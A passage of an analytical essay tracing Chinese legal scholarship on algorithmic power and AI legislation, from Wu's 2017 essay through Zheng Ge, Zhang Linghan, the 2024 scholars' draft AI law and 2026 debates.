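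He nevertheless criticizes what the field became. Whenever a new technology appears, he writes, scholars identify its risks and then propose responses. He accepts this method in principle, but says authors often assemble their lists of risks from earlier articles about older technologies, then propose remedies that are too vague to use and don't match those risks. He blames the pressure to publish, because such articles take much less preparation than basic research. He would prefer authors to start with small, specific questions and build toward general theory.

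Sun Jianwei doesn't cite Wu either, though he cites Beck on the anxiety that technology produces. Wu's essay follows the sequence Sun describes, from risk to remedy. Calling the essay routine would be unfair, since in 2017 there were few earlier articles to copy, and Wu had worked out the approach five years before when writing about patents. The complaint that the remedies don't match the risks is harder to dismiss. A court could not use an ethical charter for robots to decide who owns a picture, and "safety first" doesn't establish what the state owes a worker whose job has disappeared.

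## Zheng Ge, Zhang Linghan and the turn to algorithms and legislation

Two other legal scholars, Zheng Ge (郑戈) and Zhang Linghan (张凌寒), focused less on robots than on the people who use software to make decisions about others. In *How Digital Power Shapes the Rule of Law*, Sun and Xiao (2024) cite both as early writers on algorithmic power, the ability of those who run automated decision systems to direct or constrain other people. They date legal scholars' interest in the subject to 2018 and count more than 50 articles on it in CNKI since then. The details of Zheng's and Zhang's early arguments are unconfirmed, as is whether either scholar cited Wu.

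### Zheng Ge's question about power

Zheng is a public law scholar. His conference speaker biography on FoodTalks' *Tech Talks* page lists his fields as legal and political philosophy, constitutional law, administrative law, and law and technology. He taught at Peking University and the University of Hong Kong before moving to Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The biography also describes many of his papers as among the most cited in China, but gives no figures. His training may explain some of the difference from Wu, since constitutional lawyers tend to focus on who has power over whom, and intellectual property specialists on who owns something and which institutions should manage it.

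Zheng Ge's "AI and the Future of Law" (人工智能与法律的未来) came out in October 2017, so close to Wu's essay that neither man is likely to have drawn on the other. Zheng reportedly wanted to get past the excited media coverage by establishing what the technology did, and then to identify the real legal problems. If so, he anticipated Liu Yanhong's complaint about false problems by two years. He also reportedly asked how AI would affect the work of lawyers and judges, a question that isn't in the reported outline of Wu's essay.

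The English article *China's Grand Design of People's Smart Courts* takes up that question. Its author, George Zheng, works at the same law school as Zheng Ge and is probably the same person. He retells a fictional trial in which a Professor Neustadt beats a computer called Cyber IX in a courtroom contest, then asks it for the magnitudes of a dream, and the computer gives up. Neustadt tells the court that he had given up his humanity to gain his own powers of calculation. The story is a warning against treating judgment as calculation, and it would apply even if nobody ever proposed to make the computer a legal person.

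Zheng's 2018 article, "The Law of Algorithms and the Algorithms of Law" (算法的法律与法律的算法), reportedly argued that data and algorithms give technology companies and the state a new kind of power over individuals, and that asking people to consent to data collection protects them only weakly. Sun and Xiao confirm the conclusion in general terms, writing that both Zheng and Zhang thought intelligent algorithms made new rights necessary.

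Wu and Zheng both worried about personal data. Wu's survey treats it as one of several problems, under the heading of personality rights, whereas Zheng reportedly saw control of data as the source of the others. Wu's proposals were for the state to carry out, while Zheng's remedy was a right that a person affected by a decision could use without waiting for officials to act.

But a right is of little use to someone who doesn't know that an algorithm has harmed them, or can't afford to complain. Ding Xiaodong (2022), in *On the Legal Regulation of Algorithms*, warned that individual data rights can be hard to implement and aren't always desirable. Wu's preference for public institutions looks stronger given these problems, although his proposals said less about what an injured person could do.

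### Zhang Linghan on algorithmic power

Zhang's 2019 article is called "The Rise, Alienation and Legal Regulation of Algorithmic Power" (算法权力的兴起、异化及法律规制). "Alienation" here means roughly that a power escapes its proper purpose and turns against the people it should serve. The article probably appeared in 法商研究, the law journal of Wu's own university, which shows only that the journal accepted work on the subject.

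The argument reportedly has three steps, matching the title. Algorithms gain power because they handle more information than any human could and companies build them into services that people can hardly avoid. This power goes wrong when companies use it for their own ends, or when government agencies rely on it and escape the usual limits on officials. The law should require fair procedures for automated decisions and give individuals rights over their data.

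Later writers explain more clearly how the first two steps work. Chen Canqi (2023), in *平台滥用算法权力的法律规制* ("Legal Regulation of Platforms' Abuse of Algorithmic Power"), traces a platform's power to its technical advantage, its data and contact with users, and its capital. Chen lists abuses including misuse of data, malicious blocking, discrimination and encroachment on public power. Chen would give individuals new rights, but also impose special duties on the largest platforms and enforce competition law against them.

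In an invented example, a delivery company's fastest riders finish a route in 32 minutes, so its software cuts everyone's time limit from 40 minutes to 32. A rider who keeps to the speed limit is now late, and the software reduces his pay. The company has changed how he must behave on the road, although nobody has asked whether the software is a legal person and there has been no accident to support a tort claim. Under Zhang's approach, as reported, the questions would be who set the time limit, whether the rider can find out why it changed, and whether anyone has to listen when he objects.

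In labour law, this work has moved far from Wu's list of problems. Wu reportedly asked about workers whom machines replace, but delivery riders still have jobs. Tian Silu (2022), in *技术从属性下雇主的算法权力与法律规制* ("Employers' Algorithmic Power and Its Legal Regulation"), points out that the usual tests for an employment relationship came out of large-scale industry. These tests are based on whether a worker depends on the employer personally, economically or as part of an organisation. Tian looks instead at dependence on the employer's technology, an approach that may suit riders supervised only by an app.

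The idea also spread beyond law to management studies, where Bao Yan, Ma Weibo and colleagues (2024) review it and cite a 2022 work by Zhang. They write that algorithms supervise work, set standards of behaviour and shape what workers think, and that this both benefits and harms workers.

### From the robot to the people who run it

Wu saw human control as a reason not to treat a robot as a legal person. Writers on algorithmic power also assume that people control the machine, but they examine what those people do to others with it. Regulation then targets a firm or government agency, which already has legal personality and usually money, so the law can give it duties and make it pay.

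Criminal lawyers made a similar move. Yu Chong, in *刑事合规视野下人工智能的刑法评价进路* ("A Criminal-Law Approach to AI through Compliance"), criticised research on regulating robots that resembled science fiction and argued that criminal law should judge the developer's conduct, not the machine's "behaviour". This wasn't a complete break with Wu, who as early as 2012 had wanted to hold a technology's makers to account.

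Hao Zhibin (2023), in *算法行政的风险场景及其法律规制* ("Risk Scenarios in Algorithmic Administration"), thought that the algorithmic-power approach was not tightly reasoned, partly because scholars disagreed about what "power" meant. Some said that an algorithm is itself a power, which would bring back part of the robot problem, since the law would again have to treat software as if it acted by itself. Sun and Xiao avoid this by treating algorithms as tools that become power only when people use them on other people.

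Chen Jinghui, whose phrase "a challenge to law" Liu had borrowed, argued in 2020 that algorithmic power was best treated as a matter of due process. Sun and Xiao find this approach workable but too narrow. They write that engineers can make a surveillance system accurate and transparent but can't decide which street corner it should watch. A city could follow every procedure and still put cameras where there should be none.

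Shen Weiwei (2019) criticized even transparency, arguing in *算法透明原则的迷思* ("The Myth of Algorithmic Transparency") that making algorithms transparent in advance was usually neither feasible nor necessary. Shen preferred to hold people accountable afterward. Ding added that disclosure may mean nothing to users, help some of them game the system, or infringe intellectual property. These objections are strong against publishing code but weaker against telling the rider why his limit changed and giving him someone to complain to, because neither requires him to understand the software.

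By November 2025, scholars agreed that algorithms needed to be regulated, according to Zheng Yushuang's *人工智能算法的法律规制* ("Legal Regulation of AI Algorithms"), though what this involved remained hard to define. Scholars had not reached a similar consensus on robot personality.

### Regulations, and a law written by scholars

Chinese officials had been regulating algorithms for some time by then. The rules on recommendation algorithms, which took effect in March 2022, require platforms to let users turn off personalised recommendations and to protect the pay and rest of workers who are assigned jobs by algorithm, including delivery riders. Rules on synthetic media followed in January 2023, requiring labels on content that might mislead the public. In August 2023, interim measures on generative AI added duties covering training data and generated content. All three sets of rules put duties on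 the businesses that provide the service, and none treats software as a legal subject. This fits Zhang's approach, but it doesn't show that the officials took it from her.

*人工智能法：必要性与可行性* ("AI Law: Necessity and Feasibility"), by Yang Jianjun, Zhang Linghan, Zhou Hui and colleagues (2024), is a forum in which eight writers discussed what should come next. Zhou observed that the existing rules rank low in the legal hierarchy and are limited in scope and methods. Han Xuzhi attributed part of this to the limited remit of the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, which led it to regulate services. Han wanted a national law to cover products as well, such as driverless cars and surgical robots. But he insisted that it must regulate the development, supply and use of AI, because law can regulate only what people do.

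By then there were two academic proposals for such a law, neither of which has official standing. The Chinese Academy of Social Sciences led the Model Law. The other was the scholars' draft of 2024. Zheng Zhifeng, another contributor to the forum, attributes it to seven universities and names Zhang's, China University of Political Science and Law, first. Zhang wrote the forum's explanation of the scholars' draft, so she was at least one of its main public advocates, though which provisions she wrote is unconfirmed. She also had influence elsewhere. Chen Zengbao and Zhang Linghan (2024) wrote *算法技术的法律规制* ("Legal Regulation of Algorithm Technology") jointly for the Hangzhou Internet Court and her university, and the article lists her as a member of the United Nations' high-level advisory body on AI.

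The drafters also included Xu Xiaoben of Zhongnan University of Economics and Law, where Wu had been president. Wu's ideas could have reached the draft through him, but no known document shows that they did, so any argument that Wu influenced the draft has to be based on its provisions.

Some provisions of the draft AI law resemble Wu's proposals. In the English translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* has an article on scientific and technological ethics straight after those on the law's purpose and scope. Zhang confirms that the drafters deliberately put ethical review ahead of the other basic principles. Wu reportedly also wanted ethical norms to come first. The draft's special rules for social robots and driverless cars are similar to the special legislation on robots that he called for.

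On copyright, the draft only partly resembles Wu's essay. Both Wu and the drafters reportedly favoured protection, but the draft covers content that people create with AI assistance, while Wu was discussing content that a machine produces independently. The draft also allows developers to train models on copyrighted material in most cases, an issue that the reported outline of Wu's essay doesn't cover.

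They differ most on safety. Wu reportedly made it the leading value. Article 1 of the draft lists promoting innovation and the healthy growth of the industry before national security and the public interest. Zhang repeats a remark, from a 2023 newspaper report on Premier Li Qiang, that failing to develop is the greatest insecurity. She would exempt scientific research and free open-source AI, and let companies that had complied with the rules avoid some administrative and criminal liability. The heavier duties would fall on what the drafters call critical AI: systems in essential infrastructure, systems that seriously affect people's life, liberty or dignity, and foundation models above a certain level of capability.

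Yang Jianjun's contribution to the forum is closer to Wu on this point. Yang wanted safety to be a concern throughout the law, and preventive duties to begin with developers. He teaches at Northwest University of Political Science and Law, which publishes the journal 法律科学, but he doesn't cite Wu.

Lawyers using the same official documents could easily have written similar provisions without reading Wu. The State Council had put ethics before legislation in its 2017 plan, and Zhang herself credits the draft's people-centred approach to the Global AI Governance Initiative, which China issued in October 2023.

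### The argument over an AI law in 2026

The State Council's plan called for the first AI laws by 2025. Zheng Zhifeng reports that in June 2023 the council's office listed an AI bill among those it was preparing to send to the national legislature. Scholars still disagreed about whether China needed an AI law. Mei Xiaying (2025), in *人工智能立法的基本问题* ("The Fundamental Issues of AI Law"), thought the time was not fully ripe for a unified law, partly because lawmakers were still changing how they thought about the subject. Mei wanted legislation to start from deep-learning algorithms and the relations between people and machines.

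In June 2026 Sun Xiaoxia, who co-wrote the article on digital power, said China was committed to more research on AI legislation and to moving the drafting forward. A comprehensive law therefore still seemed some way off. It is unconfirmed whether an official draft appeared later in the year.

Sun Xiaoxia (2026), in *中國人工智能立法* ("AI Legislation in China"), published in the Hong Kong journal 二十一世紀, argued that an AI law shouldn't begin with a list of risks. He distinguished what a system can do (能), its understanding and judgment (智), and the task people give it (事). In his account, danger arises when these don't match, so an opaque but highly autonomous model may do little harm in a game and a great deal in a hospital. He would put judgment and human control first in courts and schools, set strict standards for both ability and judgment in medicine and driving, and put efficiency first in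 media and industry, within limits that protect copyright, truth and workers.

He argues that people who fear AI commit the conjunction fallacy by assuming that bias, unemployment, privacy breaches and superintelligence will all arrive together. He is right that several events are less likely to happen together than any one of them alone. But people can list risks without assuming that all of them will happen. Lawmakers may write such a list because any single item would be bad enough, and the chance that at least one will happen can only rise as the list gets longer.

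Sun also criticizes the European Union's AI Act for classifying systems mainly by field and by consequences for basic rights, with too little attention to capability. This criticism is only partly fair. Cheng Ying noted in the 2024 forum that the Act gives special attention to general-purpose AI that poses systemic risk, and the scholars' draft already used capability to identify critical AI. Sun's own scheme still requires someone to work out what could go wrong in a courtroom or a hospital, so it only postpones listing the risks.

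He leaves the old question of legal personality for robots slightly open. If lawyers one day discuss a limited form of it for highly autonomous AI, he writes, the purpose should be to allocate liability and risk more effectively, not to recognise the machine as a subject. For now he would keep responsibility mainly with developers, deployers and users.

A month earlier, Wang Yi (2026) had argued in *可信任导向下人工智能立法的目的重构与规范展开* ("Reconstructing the Purpose of AI Legislation around Trust") that a dedicated AI law should instead make trust its purpose, because legal scholars kept trying to balance safety, efficiency and innovation and never agreed on the weights. Users who trust a system share their data more readily, and companies that trust the regulator to be consistent spend less on protecting themselves and more on research.

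Trust connects these aims, but it can't settle every conflict between them. People may trust a dangerous system because it is convenient, or distrust a safe one after a single bad news story. Wang Yi partly addresses this problem by tying trust to things that regulators can check, such as data security, fairness, explanations and redress. But regulation then depends mostly on those standards rather than on trust itself, and lawmakers still have to decide how strict each should be.

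Wang Yi's detailed proposals are more useful. An explanation should let users grasp the basis of a decision without having to learn the technology, and should be more specific in medicine, sentencing and lending. When a public authority uses AI, the explanation should come with a way to challenge the result. Wang Yi also favours liability rules that change over a system's life. During design and development, for example, the law would presume the developer was at fault unless the developer proved otherwise, while strict liability would be the main rule once the public was using the system. Someone injured by a driverless car would then have a much better chance of compensation than under the 2017 rules.

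Zhao Jingwu and Zhou Ruijue wrote in the 2024 forum that preventing risk had become something like the general paradigm of Chinese research on AI law. Wu took the same approach, but neither Sun Xiaoxia nor Wang Yi cites his essay in their 2026 articles, and nobody in the forum does either. Sun's 2026 article also doesn't cite Zheng Ge or Zhang Linghan, though he and Xiao cited both in 2024. Wang Yi does cite Zhang's 2024 article on what kind of AI law China needs, which, like Wu's essay, appeared in 法律科学.

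Two footnotes cite other scholars where Wu's essay would also have been suitable. For the claim that AI increases the uncertainty and risk of modern society, Wang Yi cites a 2018 article by Ma Changshan on AI's social risks and their legal regulation, also in 法律科学. Yang cites a 2017 piece by Wang Liming when listing the areas of law that AI disturbs, including personality rights, intellectual property and tort.

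The latest confirmed citations of Wu's essay date from 2019. Feng Jie and Shi Guanbin cited it that year on whether robots could be legal subjects, and Zhang Shouwen (2019) apparently cited it on the same question in *人工智能产业发展的经济法规制* ("Economic-Law Regulation of the AI Industry"). Later citations very probably exist, because thousands of articles on digital law have appeared since then. But Wu's essay is a general survey, and an author who needs a reference for the claim that AI creates social risks can now choose from many newer ones. There is little reason to cite Wu's unless the subject is the status of robots, on which he took a position that others could quote.
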